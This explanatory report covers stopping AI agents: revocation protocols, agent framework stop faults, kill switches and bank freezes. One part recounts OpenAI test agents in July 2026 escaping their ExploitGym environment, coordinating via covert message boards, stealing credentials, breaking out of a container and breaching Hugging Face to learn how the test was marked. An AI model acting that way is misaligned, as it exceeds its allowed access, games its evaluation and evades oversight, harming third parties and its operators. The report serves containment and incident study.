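Revoking an agent's token blocks new requests that use it, but does not cancel work that other services have already accepted and may not stop programs that the agent has started.

Suppose the photographer's business has grown into a studio whose systems all accept tokens from one identity provider. One Monday the agent misreads a client's list and starts ordering the wrong prints. The administrator revokes its token at 10:00. By then the agent has started three sub-agents to do parts of its task, queued a $1,800 payment to the print lab and scheduled a repeat order for the next morning. Every service looks up the token on each request, so none relies on an out-of-date answer.

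| Work | What keeps it going | What happens after 10:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent uploading pictures to the lab | A copy of the revoked token | The current upload finishes and the next request fails |
| Sub-agent emailing clients | Its own one-hour token, which it got at 9:50 using the agent's token | It keeps sending emails until 10:50 |
| Sub-agent ordering albums | A job that an outside design company accepted at 9:30 | The company finishes the albums and bills the studio |
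| Payment to the lab | An entry in the accounting system, which checked the token at 9:55 | The money leaves at noon |
| Repeat order | The scheduling service's own login | It starts at 6:00 on Tuesday |

Only the uploads stop promptly. The identity provider could also cancel the token that the emailing sub-agent obtained, if it keeps track of which tokens came from which. That would not stop the work in the last three rows, because the design company and the accounting system checked the agent's permission when they accepted the work and will not check again, and the scheduler never needed the agent's token. Somebody has to find each of these items and cancel it directly with the company or system that has it.

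### Revoking a grant and everything that came from it

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, propose a way to stop all the work that descends from one grant of permission, which they call a root. A carrier is anything that can keep the grant's authority in effect, such as a token, sub-agent, queued message, timer or reservation.

Their goal is "root-scoped authorization quiescence". A grant has reached it when four things are true:

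1. Nobody can issue new authority under the grant.
2. Every service that could carry out a protected action has put up a fence, a rule that refuses any further action relying on the grant.
3. An exact record covers each relevant action that a service accepted before its fence went up.
4. Every remaining carrier has ended, has lost the ability to cause new actions, or has moved to a separate permission that is still valid.

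Formally, the second condition is that if service *p* accepts an action *k* that relies on the retired grant, *k* must come before *b* in *p*'s own log, where *b* is the moment when *p* put up its fence. The system can be quiescent even if an agent is still running or an action accepted before the fence has yet to go through.

A central ledger first retires the grant and finalizes the list of services and messages to account for. The services cannot all start blocking the retired grant at that instant, so some actions may still go through, and each service has to produce a receipt for them. Messages between services need separate treatment. The scheduler could correctly report an empty outbox just before it sends an order, and the lab could correctly report an empty inbox just before the order arrives, so both reports would miss it. Zhu and Wang therefore give each message a unique identifier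 and match every message sent to a recorded outcome.

The result is "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate". If a service doesn't answer, the result is indeterminate however long the administrator waits.

Whether the fence stops the studio's payment depends on where it is placed. If the accounting system treats the payment as final once it enters the queue at 9:55, the protocol only records that the money will leave at noon. A fence at the point where money leaves the account would stop the payment.

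Cancelling everything connected to a grant can also cancel too much. Suppose a second employee has independently authorised the same album sub-agent. Deleting the sub-agent would destroy that employee's work, but leaving it running might let it continue the first job under the second employee's authority. The protocol lets a task continue only if another current permission by itself authorises exactly the same remaining operation, and it records the switch to that permission.

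Zhu and Wang tested a prototype on 17 cases. They used a local worker program, with harmless records in place of real emails or payments. In the main comparison, the worker had already scheduled an action when the stop arrived.

| What the controller did | Runs | Scheduled action |
|---|---|---|
| Sent a cancellation, which the worker acknowledged | 2 | Accepted |
| Also retired the grant | 1 | Accepted |
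| Also put up a fence at the receiving service | 2 | Refused |

The fence also worked after a restart and against a program that had already loaded the old permissions. All 17 cases ended as the researchers had specified in advance, and a separately written checker rejected all 44 records that they had deliberately altered. This is good evidence that the prototype follows its own rules. No real mail companies or banks took part, so we can learn little from the tests about how they would behave.

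The researchers' proofs also depend on a complete list of the services that the agent's work can reach. The studio could probably list its own systems, but it would need the design company to put up a fence and issue receipts. Without those, the verdict should be indeterminate.

### Confirming that nothing happened afterwards

Liu and colleagues, who recommended waiting for confirmed outcomes after their gateway experiment, also give a formal rule for doing so. They divide a revocation into six stages:

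- **C0:** the issuer records the revocation.
- **C1:** the sender queues a notice.
- **C2:** the receiver acknowledges the notice.
- **C3:** the receiver verifies and stores it.
- **C4:** every gateway that should enforce the revocation confirms that it is doing so.
- **C5:** independent records show that no forbidden action took effect during a set period.

Their rule for an edge of delegated authority *e*, a set of gateways *G* and an observation period *W* is:

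*complete(e, W) = C0 and, for every gateway in G, C4 and C5 during W*

Records need to go beyond C3 because two revocations can have identical records up to that point and still end differently. All the gateways might block the agent after one revocation, while after the other, one gateway never receives the revocation and lets an action through. Anyone who sees only the records up to C3 must give both the same verdict, so they will be wrong about one of them.

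Confirmation from every gateway still isn't enough, because a gateway might confirm late, after an action has gone through. Liu and colleagues applied three definitions of completion to eight test cases, only one of which was complete. C3 wrongly passed all seven incomplete cases, C4 wrongly passed five, and the full rule wrongly passed none. The researchers wrote the cases themselves, so these figures illustrate the logic and do not estimate an error rate. They also reproduced their earlier result with a different enforcement program.

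Sending notices by a second route can reduce the number of calls that gateways wrongly allow, but it adds message traffic. In a simulation with 1,000 gateways where a fifth of the notices to gateways were suppressed, each gateway wrongly allowed about 51 calls when gateways checked a shared log, compared with 0.9 when an independent repair route was added. When half the notices were suppressed, the repair route kept wrongly allowed calls to 1.7 per gateway but exceeded the researchers' limit on message traffic.

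A "complete" verdict covers only the listed gateways and calls, and only until the period ends. If the studio watched its systems from 10:00 to 11:00, it would miss the payment at noon and the order on Tuesday. The period must be at least as long as the longest delay in any queue or schedule, which for some businesses could be months.

### Stop commands that don't fully stop

The administrator might also press "stop" in the agent's own program. Many developers build these programs with agent frameworks, software libraries that supply the agent's loop, approval requests and cancellation. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six of them: LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI.

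Khan sets four requirements for a stop: an action that needs approval should not take effect before the decision, a rejected action should never take effect, resuming should not repeat an action, and nothing should take effect after the framework reports a cancellation or timeout. Khan tested these with small fixed programs that used no AI model, and recorded exactly when each simulated action took effect.

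| Command | What went wrong | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Pause for approval | Another action in the same step took effect during the pause | All except CrewAI, which asks for review only afterwards |
| Resume after approval | The framework repeated an earlier action | LangGraph, LangGraph.js |
| Cancel | An action took effect after the framework reported the cancellation | All six, in at least one configuration |
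| Time out | An action took effect after the program reported the timeout | LangGraph, LangGraph.js, Microsoft Agent Framework |

The cancellation fault arises because the framework can stop waiting for a tool without being able to interrupt it. In Python, three frameworks cancelled a tool cleanly if it ran as a function that regularly hands back control, but the same tool on a separate worker thread ran to the end even after the cancellation. An operator who presses "stop" has no obvious way to know which way the tool is running. Khan considers the damage limited because the fault normally affects only the one action in progress, but that action might be a payment.

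LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no built-in timeout for a whole run, so Khan set deadlines from outside. CrewAI reported its timeout only after the late action had finished, while OpenAI Agents SDK did not allow a timeout on a tool that it could not interrupt. That restriction is inconvenient for developers, but it keeps them from relying on a timeout that would not stop the tool.

Khan also ran live models on three tasks chosen to provoke the approval fault. Of 1,200 runs in LangGraph, 215 let an action take effect during the approval pause: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with a DeepSeek model. This happened every time a model requested the risky action together with a harmless lookup. The test program deliberately put the pause and the action on parallel branches, so these results don't show how often the fault occurs in ordinary use.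 In an independent set of customer-service tasks, none of the 71 relevant batches combined a risky action with a harmless lookup.

Khan also found some evidence outside the laboratory, in 13 public bug reports of related failures. One describes a LlamaIndex program that ran to completion after its run was cancelled or timed out. Khan found no report of an action taking effect during an approval pause, so the evidence for that fault comes from the tests.

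The proposed fix, a prototype called SoundGate, sits outside the framework. A tool must get its approval immediately before each action, and once somebody cancels a run, SoundGate blocks all further actions from that run. In the 1,200 live runs with SoundGate, no action got through during the pause. On a separate benchmark, the check added about a millisecond to each write.

A tool can bypass SoundGate by never calling it. Khan used operating-system rules to block such tools from the network. This worked in tests, but it only covers machines the operator controls. SoundGate also identifies actions by run, so if the studio's sub-agents had separate run identifiers, somebody would need to cancel each run.

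### Commercial kill switches

Security companies now sell tools to stop agents. CrowdStrike, whose software protects companies' computers, released its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026), the working version blocks an agent from its AI models at the gateway that carries its requests to them, whether CrowdStrike or another company runs that gateway.

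CrowdStrike's advertising goes further. Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026) quotes a CrowdStrike press release that describes ending an agent where it runs, preventing it from restarting and cutting off its access to the company network. EconoTimes reports that controls for individual computers, cloud systems, identities, online applications and browsers were still in development at launch. CrowdStrike planned to add termination on individual computers soon but gave no date. CrowdStrike (2026) describes the release as control over model access and a foundation for wider containment.

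Blocking the model doesn't stop everything an agent has started or delegated. At the studio, it would stop the uploading and emailing sub-agents from making new plans, provided that their requests go through the gateway, but they could still finish steps they had already received. The studio can't block the design company's model. The accounting system doesn't need a model to send a payment, nor does a scheduler need one to repeat an order. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* (2026) therefore overstates the result when it describes an agent that keeps running but can't act.

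The button works best alongside revocation, since each covers some of what the other misses. PYMNTS contrasts the button with Microsoft's approach, which reduces an agent's powers as its risk rises, and Cisco's, which screens each request. Many companies have no automatic control. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026 and found that only 11% of organisations automatically blocked an agent that overstepped, though 65% had experienced an agent-related incident in the past year.

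In comments to CSO Online quoted by Slashdot, Gartner analyst Apeksha Kaushik called the product "an emergency brake, not a rewind button." It cannot unsend messages or undo changes, and it may not reverse transactions that have already begun. Other analysts in the same article want to see it used widely in live systems before judging how well it works.

### Leaving the work in a safe state

Even a stop that works perfectly can leave unfinished work and uncorrected mistakes. If the uploads end halfway, the lab may print half an order. If the administrator cancels the payment but not the order, the lab will do the work and send a bill. Some clients will have received the wrong delivery date, and the agent can no longer email them a correction because it has lost access to the mailbox.

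The consequences can be much worse when an agent controls physical systems. *The Law of Stop* imagines an agent that controls a country's energy supply and diverts power to its own computing, shutting down the desalination plants that provide most of the drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants. Their capacity returns over several days, and the population has no other supply in the meantime. The people who stop such an agent also need a way to restore the water.

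The operator should therefore decide beforehand how each kind of task should be left when the agent is stopped. For the studio, this might mean holding queued payments, suspending scheduled jobs and asking the lab not to print until a person has checked the order. A hold is usually better than a cancellation because it is easier to reverse if the administrator was mistaken. Delays also help, because the administrator has two hours to catch the queued payment and 20 hours to catch the scheduled order.

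Whether to block everything or let some work finish depends on the task. Liu and colleagues suggest that high-impact work might pause until gateways confirm the revocation, require a new check for each action, or end, but their experiments do not show that one policy is best for every case. An agent copying confidential files should lose access at once, even if that leaves a half-written file. But stopping an agent partway through moving patient records between two databases could make the records unusable.

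Giving a misbehaving agent extra time to tidy up would be risky, because it could use that time to do more harm. It is better to have a person or a simple separate program do the clean-up, with a credential that permits nothing else. For instance, the studio's clean-up program might be allowed to hold payments and cancel orders, but not to create either.

If the agent later resumes, it also needs an accurate account of what happened. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a technical guide to the programs that run agents, recommends separate messages for an action that did not start, one that did not finish and one that another agent stopped. In one fault it describes, a stop closes a pending approval request, and the program tells the model that the user denied the action and that it should not retry. In another, the program stops correctly but then crashes on exit and skips its end-of-session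 tasks. If the studio had put its instruction to hold payments among those tasks, the $1,800 would still go out at noon.

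## How revocation worked against OpenAI's agents in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies revoked credentials the agents were using. Unlike in the Salesloft thefts, where a person had stolen a chatbot's tokens, the agents themselves were looking for ways around each cut-off.

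OpenAI had trained the models and ran the agents and the machines they worked on, so it needed nobody's permission to stop them. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had relaxed some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It had blocked direct internet access, but the agents could download software through JFrog's Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI ran internally.

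The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used a message board that OpenAI never intended to exist. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the test would be marked. Roughly 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

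### The revocation of 5 July

OpenAI had given many test environments the same credential so that agents could download packages. On 26 June, agents used this credential and a flaw in Artifactory to gain administrator access, then created their own administrator accounts. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

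Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed Artifactory. On 5 July, responders found signs of the break-in, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt server running by 01:16 on 6 July (all times are UTC), with the known flaw blocked and the shared credential removed from new test environments. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the revocation to 4 July, based on an OpenAI talk at a security conference. OpenAI's later report dates only the outage to that day.

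The repair seemed to hold at first, as three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed on 6 July. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and at 00:06 on 8 July an agent reached the public internet again. That was 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, but only about three hours after the first agents in METR's records started running. By that afternoon the agents had a new message board.

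Revoking the old credentials closed only one of several routes through the Artifactory server. The new message board didn't need those credentials, because the server still accepted some requests from programs that had not logged in. On 9 July, agents that had not logged in obtained tokens valid for a year, but they tried and failed to use these to gain administrator access.

Rebuilding the server deleted the agents' old messages but couldn't change what the research model had learned. OpenAI had trained that model during the weeks when agents could use the first message board. A later review by OpenAI found that the training had rewarded improvised communication between agents, which probably made the idea of communicating through Artifactory more obvious to them.

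In late May, another team at OpenAI had already seen an agent use the message board and agents reach the internet. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the board or understand its significance. They fixed a compromised server and then let the agents back onto it.

### Cutting the agents off from Hugging Face

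Over the next two days the agents found credentials that other people had exposed on the internet. On 9 July they found a login for an account at a storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1, and on 10 July they found 14 working Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset. OpenAI had not issued any of these credentials, so it could not have revoked them itself. OpenAI (2026) reported in an update on 28 July that the models had accessed four accounts on four services besides Hugging Face during the incident.

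One of the agents' bases was an application running at Modal, a cloud company. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a Modal customer had left the application unsecured and open to the public. Hugging Face amended its account to make clear that the agents had broken into this application and had not compromised Modal's own infrastructure, according to the article.

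On 11 July the agents used flaws in Hugging Face's software and the exposed tokens to enter its production systems. There they collected more powerful credentials, including some for its cloud accounts, internal messaging and source code. They had administrator-level access to several groups of servers less than 13 hours after first running a command on one of the company's servers.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it revoked and replaced the affected credentials, fixed the flaws and rebuilt the compromised machines. It also contacted Modal to have the agents locked out of the customer's application. The break-in had happened over a weekend. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

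METR's records support the conclusion that the cut-off worked. One of the remaining agents noticed that a token had expired, considered making a new one, found that it lacked the access to do so and decided to wait. Another mistook the refusals for an overloaded service. A third posted on the message board that its token no longer worked. These are only three examples, and because METR's review ended on 13 July, it could not show whether such agents later tried to regain access.

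However, the attack shrank mainly because many of the agents had stopped simultaneously at about 01:30 on 12 July, rather than because of revocation. They included all 11 that METR's analysis identified as the most important coordinators. METR suspects that some outside process killed them but does not know what it was. If they had kept running, Hugging Face would have had to keep out a much larger and better organised group.

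OpenAI's response has had no comparable independent check, because METR's review did not cover the quality of OpenAI's investigation or its planned fixes. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under review as 7 to 13 July. METR gives the official start as 26 June, although almost all the transcripts it read were from 7 July or later. METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and warns that these agents made mistakes.

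Safeguards that stop attackers from using a model may also stop their victims from using it. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's, but the providers' safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on its own computers, and says it finished in hours work that would usually take days.

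### What a one-hour token would have allowed

Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents over four and a half days, from 9 to 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily totals, which can be used to estimate how much agents could do with a revoked token before it expired.

| Period | Actions | Average in one hour | Average in five minutes |
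|---|---|---|---|
| Whole intrusion (4.5 days) | 17,600 | 163 | 14 |
| Busiest day (11 July) | 7,677 | 320 | 27 |

The agents averaged one action every 22 seconds, and one every 11 seconds on 11 July, their busiest day. If Hugging Face had revoked a one-hour token just after issuing it, but its services had kept accepting the token until it expired, the agents could have taken 163 more actions at their average pace, or 320 at the 11 July pace. These figures assume that every action relied on that token.

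These figures probably overstate what one token would have allowed, because the agents used many credentials and took some of their actions outside Hugging Face. Most of the actions also failed, as Forlini notes, but a few successes were enough. The agents posted Hugging Face's internal credentials on the message board 26 minutes after first extracting data from one of its servers, so even a one-hour token would have lasted long enough for other agents to use it.

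Shorter-lived tokens would have done little to limit the intrusion overall, and detecting it a day earlier would have helped far more. The agents first extracted internal data at 04:38 on 11 July and were still copying source code at 00:54 on 13 July, more than 44 hours later. Replacing one-hour tokens with five-minute ones would have ended their access at most 55 minutes sooner after a revocation, about 2% of that time.

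Short lifetimes also work only if the thief can't get the next token. Some of the credentials the agents collected were temporary ones, which a cloud company issues to each server and regularly replaces. An agent that still controls the server can collect the replacement. Hugging Face therefore had to remove the agents from its machines as well as revoke the stolen credentials.

### New administrator credentials on 19 July

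The agents had meanwhile broken into OpenAI's rebuilt Artifactory server. On 13 July they stole its signing key and used it to make an administrator token. They also left key material in a part of the server that anyone on the internal network could read without logging in.

Six days later, agents in a separate test run found this material. They ran on a different internal model from the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. They used the leftover key to make new administrator credentials, which Artifactory accepted. Revoking the earlier tokens would not have prevented this, because the key could be used to make new ones. The agents also did not need to keep a program hidden on the server.

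A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 on 19 July, but responders did not begin stopping the test runs until 17:37. Much of the damage happened in those five and a half hours:

- **14:43:** Agents read 956 secrets from a cloud storage service, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.
- **15:59:** They broke out of their container and took control of the machine underneath it.
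- **16:48:** An agent created another administrator account.

Responders deleted that account at 00:55 on 20 July, eight hours after the agent created it. In the first hours of that day, they removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had made.

Deciding sooner to stop the runs would have prevented more harm than deleting the accounts faster. OpenAI has since told its teams to pause the activity behind a severe alert if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds. OpenAI estimates that its newer monitoring system, which reads the models' reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

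### How two investigations became one

For several days, neither company knew that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face wrote in its 16 July disclosure that it did not know which model had powered the attack, and suggested it was either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted model with published weights. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruders had affected OpenAI's data.

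Stolen credentials connected OpenAI's agents to the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating the alert of 19 July, OpenAI's security team examined a file at Organization 1 and traced it to an account that agents had been using to store stolen data and tools. Files from that account contained Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials revoked. According to Willison, OpenAI then learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attackers had used them.

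Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of the stolen credentials during its own response. Its investigators had also found the same Organization 1 storage account and the network name of OpenAI's internal Artifactory server. Together, these matches were much stronger evidence than any one of them. An unrelated attacker could have used the Organization 1 account, because its login had been public, but would have been much less likely to leave all three.

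OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July. It wrote in that first statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. According to the later timeline, the discovery came three days after Hugging Face published its disclosure.

Hugging Face could cut off the agents' access without knowing who was behind them, because it controlled the credentials and the servers. Stopping the agents themselves was up to OpenAI, which did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI had records of what its models were doing, but nobody had connected those records to the attack. The agents continued to attack OpenAI's own systems between 13 and 19 July.

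### Rebuilding the systems and halting the model

Revoking credentials and deleting accounts dealt with only part of what the agents had obtained.

| What the agents had | How responders dealt with it |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face credentials | Hugging Face revoked and replaced them |
| 22 administrator accounts | OpenAI deleted them |
| Six groups of running programs on OpenAI's servers | OpenAI shut them down |
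| Message boards spread over 311 storage areas | OpenAI disabled those areas |
| Control of servers at both companies | Each company rebuilt the affected machines |
| A way to make valid Artifactory credentials | OpenAI blocked the test environments' access to Artifactory, then removed it from them |
| Further chances to attempt the test | OpenAI stopped the current runs and blocked new ones |

OpenAI also started rebuilding the database and storage connected to the compromised servers. An agent that controls a server can change its programs or copy other credentials from it. Rebuilding the machine is safer than trying to find and undo every change, because some changes may go unnoticed.

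OpenAI had resumed the tests on 7 July, and if it had done so again, even a rebuilt system would have faced the same agents. OpenAI therefore halted the research model too. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work using that family of models and locked down their weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference (running trained models) for the research model and models derived from it.

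Stopping the research model alone would not have been enough on 19 July, because another model had found the leftover key. The order to stop ExploitGym covered both models. Halting a model also requires finding every copy. On 28 July OpenAI announced that it had deactivated the research model. It also corrected its earlier description of the model as "pre-release", saying it had never intended to release it. The next day OpenAI shut down another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family. Few people had been using that checkpoint, and OpenAI does not link it to the attack on Hugging Face.

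## Freezing bank accounts under sanctions and fraud rules

A bank needs a legal reason to keep customers from their own money, usually under sanctions law or fraud rules, whereas Hugging Face could revoke its own tokens without asking anyone. Under sanctions law, a government names a person or company, and every bank in its jurisdiction must block that party's accounts. Under fraud rules, a bank holds or returns a particular payment because someone has reported it stolen. A fraud hold can take effect on the day of the theft, but only on accounts that someone has traced, while sanctions take much longer to prepare but also cover accounts that investigators haven't found.

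### From an evidence file to a blocked account

A government's naming of a person or entity as subject to sanctions is called a designation. The details differ between authorities, but the steps are similar:

1. Officials write a file that identifies the target and sets out the case. Training material from the BVI Financial Services Commission (2021), the financial regulator of the British Virgin Islands, gives the international standard for terrorism cases as "reasonable grounds". The target need not be facing criminal charges.
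2. The responsible authority approves the listing. In the US this is usually the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, and in the UK a minister. The EU needs its member states to agree unanimously, and a UN sanctions committee needs a consensus of its 15 members.
3. The authority publishes the name, along with details such as aliases, date of birth and passport numbers.
4. Banks load the new entry into software that compares it with their customers and with the parties to each payment. Staff then check the possible matches, because many people share a name.
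5. The bank blocks the account. As Efing, Goldbach and Nitsch (2018), in *Freeze! Financial Sanctions and Bank Responses*, explain, an EU asset freeze stops the target from using existing funds and stops others from providing new funds or financial services.
6. The bank reports what it has blocked. US banks have ten business days to do this, and UK banks must do it as soon as practicable.

A freeze can also cover companies that are not on the list. US rules block any company in which listed people together own at least 50%, so a bank has to know who owns its corporate customers.

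The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, tells countries to freeze terrorists' assets "without delay". When the UN lists someone, this ideally means within hours of its decision. When a country lists someone itself, the period starts once it has reasonable grounds to suspect them. Rietbroek, a sanctions specialist, notes that this rule is one of six that the FATF considers vital for every country, and that poor ratings on three of the six can lead to closer review. FATF evaluators have repeatedly criticised EU countries because the EU sometimes took days or weeks to copy new UN listings into its own law. Several members have since passed national laws to cover the delay.

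For UN listings, "without delay" covers only the time after the decision. Detection, attribution and the decision itself can take months.

### How much money gets past a freeze

Very little money moves through an account once it is frozen. *The Effects of Sanctions on Russian Banks in TARGET2 Transactions Data* (Drott, Goldbach and Nitsch, 2024) uses daily records from the eurozone's main system for large payments to compare Russian banks under EU sanctions with other Russian banks, before and after each measure. The estimates imply that payments to and from banks fell by about 99% when the EU froze their funds after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Excluding a bank from SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use to arrange international transfers, had an even larger effect.

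The EU announced the SWIFT exclusions a few days before they took effect, and payments to and from the affected banks fell by about 99% in those few days. Banks also did more than the law required. A separate measure restricted lending to certain Russian banks and trading in their securities, and it reduced their payments by almost 90% even though it did not directly restrict payments. Such caution makes a freeze more effective but can also harm people it was not meant to target. In June 2026 the FATF (2026) amended its rule on terrorist assets to keep sanctions from blocking humanitarian aid.

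Most of the money that escapes a freeze therefore moves before the freeze starts or through accounts that it doesn't cover. Drott and colleagues could not see whether the Russian banks had moved payments to other systems, such as China's.

Two sources suggest that people move money when they expect sanctions. LeBlanc (2014), in *Chart*, used US Treasury data to show that Russians withdrew about $13.5 billion from American banks in March 2014, the month after Russian forces entered Crimea. OCCRP's *Western Banks Sent Billions in Cash to Russia* (2025) reports that three global companies moved over $12 billion in foreign banknotes to Russia shortly before the 2022 invasion. Neither figure shows how much of the money belonged to people whom governments later sanctioned, and some owners may have had other reasons to move it.

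*Bypassing Sanctions* (Langenmayr, Tovmasyan and Vosseler, 2025) compared offshore deposits from sanctioned and unsanctioned countries after US and EU financial sanctions imposed between 1996 and 2015. Sanctions on individuals increased offshore deposits, while broader financial sanctions reduced them because people brought money home. After the annexation of Crimea, Russian offshore deposits rose by 15% relative to an estimate, based on other countries' data, of their level without sanctions. The study uses country totals, so it can't show whether the sanctioned individuals moved the money. *Sanction-busting through tax havens*, another study of bank deposits, found that targets reduced their funds in the countries imposing sanctions and increased them in tax havens.

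How banks respond to sanctions also depends on where they are. The published version of *Freeze!* (Efing, Goldbach and colleagues, 2023) used confidential reports to Germany's central bank on how much each German bank, and each of its foreign branches and subsidiaries, had lent in each country from 2002 to 2015. After sanctions, banks in Germany reduced their lending in the targeted countries by about 37%, but their foreign affiliates often increased it, particularly where the host country had not imposed the sanctions or had weak institutions. *Financial sanctions*, in The Conversation, reports that affiliates outside FATF countries increased their positions by 95% relative to German banks in FATF countries. For affiliates in countries that the FATF had blacklisted, the increase was 151%.

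Those percentages make the leak look larger than it was. In the 2018 version of the study, affiliates outside FATF countries held only 2.6% of all foreign affiliates' assets in sanctioned countries. The reports also identify borrowers only by country and type, so much of the new lending may have gone legally to people not on any list. Efing and colleagues suggest that banking groups may have moved lawful business to places with less paperwork. The study is therefore better evidence of uneven enforcement than of frozen money escaping. Money can also go through a third country. *You're Banned! The Effect of Sanctions on German Cross-Border Financial Flows* (Besedes, Goldbach and Nitsch, 2017) found that when the EU imposed sanctions without the UN, financial flows with the target's main trading partners increased.

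A listed person may also open a new account if nobody checks the name. UT Austin's *Sanctions Against Russians Twice as Effective Since Ukraine Invasion* (2023) describes a test in which researchers sent about 5,000 emails to law firms and other companies that set up businesses, asking for shell companies and international bank accounts. Half the emails used the names of Russians under sanctions, and the rest used invented customers in countries such as Australia. In 2019 and 2020, emails with listed names got about as much help as the others. By May 2022, getting help under a listed name was much harder. The names were public throughout, so the difference probably came from how carefully companies checked them.

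### Recalling a stolen payment

Under fraud rules, a freeze usually starts when a victim asks their bank to recall a payment. That bank contacts the recipient's bank, which can hold the money if it is still there. Some countries also let banks or police stop a payment before it leaves. British banks can delay a transfer by up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, and a Singapore law in force since July 2025 lets police restrict the account of somebody who seems about to pay a scammer.

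In the US, an FBI team speeds up payment recalls through a process called the Financial Fraud Kill Chain. According to the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*, the team checks whether a victim's complaint meets its criteria, then sends the transaction details to a known contact at the recipient's bank and asks for a freeze, which doesn't require a sanctions designation. For international transfers, the team works with the Treasury's financial crime unit and police abroad.

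The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives the results below. The attempted theft for international cases is the FBI's overall figure minus its domestic figure.

| 2025 | Incidents | Attempted theft | Frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 3,574 | $833 million | $507 million | 61% |
| International | 326 | $331 million | $172 million | 52% |
| Total | 3,900 | $1,164 million | $679 million | 58% |

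The team got good results in the cases it took on, but these were fewer than 0.4% of the roughly one million complaints that the FBI received. The average attempted theft in these cases was about $298,000, whereas the average loss across all complaints was $20,699. The $679 million is only about 3% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses, more than half of which involved cryptocurrency. Banks also recover money without the FBI, so 3% is not a national recovery rate.

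Having the right contact can matter as much as acting quickly. In August 2025 a family buying a house sent more than $449,000 to a thief who had impersonated their lawyers by email. The family reported the fraud to their bank, and the real lawyers tried and failed to reach the recipient's bank. When the FBI team asked for a freeze, the recipient's bank replied that the full amount was still in the account and on hold.

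Singapore's figures cover all reported scams, so they better show how much scam money escapes freezing overall. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) says that the force's Anti-Scam Centre "recovered" more than S$97.7 million in the first half of 2026, or 24% of the approximately S$410.6 million that victims lost. A footnote explains that "recovered" means frozen by the police, not returned to the victims. For the first half of 2025, ScamShield (2025), a government anti-scam service, gave a figure of S$56.7 million, or 11% of that period's losses.

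The centre has added staff to trace cryptocurrency, and one bank has had employees working alongside the police since March 2025. These changes may have helped, but a few large cases can also change the figures considerably. BusinessWorld's *Singaporeans lost record $822M to scams in 2024* reports that four cases accounted for S$237.9 million of that year's losses. Warning people in time saved more than freezing accounts did. The police estimate that they and their partners prevented at least S$127.1 million in losses in the first half of 2026 by intervening while victims were still being deceived.

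### Chains of intermediary accounts

Thieves rarely leave money in the account that first receives it. They pass it through other people's accounts, known as mule accounts, whose owners may be accomplices or victims of deception. In March 2025 a homebuyer in Missouri sent over $1.3 million to one such account. Its owner was the victim of a different scam, and the scammers had told the owner to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The FBI asked the American bank to freeze the account, then started the international process for the transfer to Hong Kong.

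Whether investigators can catch up with the money depends on how fast it moves. Suppose it stays in each account for *h* minutes. The victim reports the theft after *L* minutes, and investigators need *b* minutes to trace the money to each account in turn and get the bank to freeze it. They catch it in the *k*th account if:

*L + kb < kh*

The table uses invented figures.

| Report after (*L*) | Time in each account (*h*) | Time to trace and freeze (*b*) | Where investigators catch the money |
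|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 40 minutes | Second account |
| 2 hours | 60 minutes | 40 minutes | Seventh account |
| 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 40 minutes | Never |
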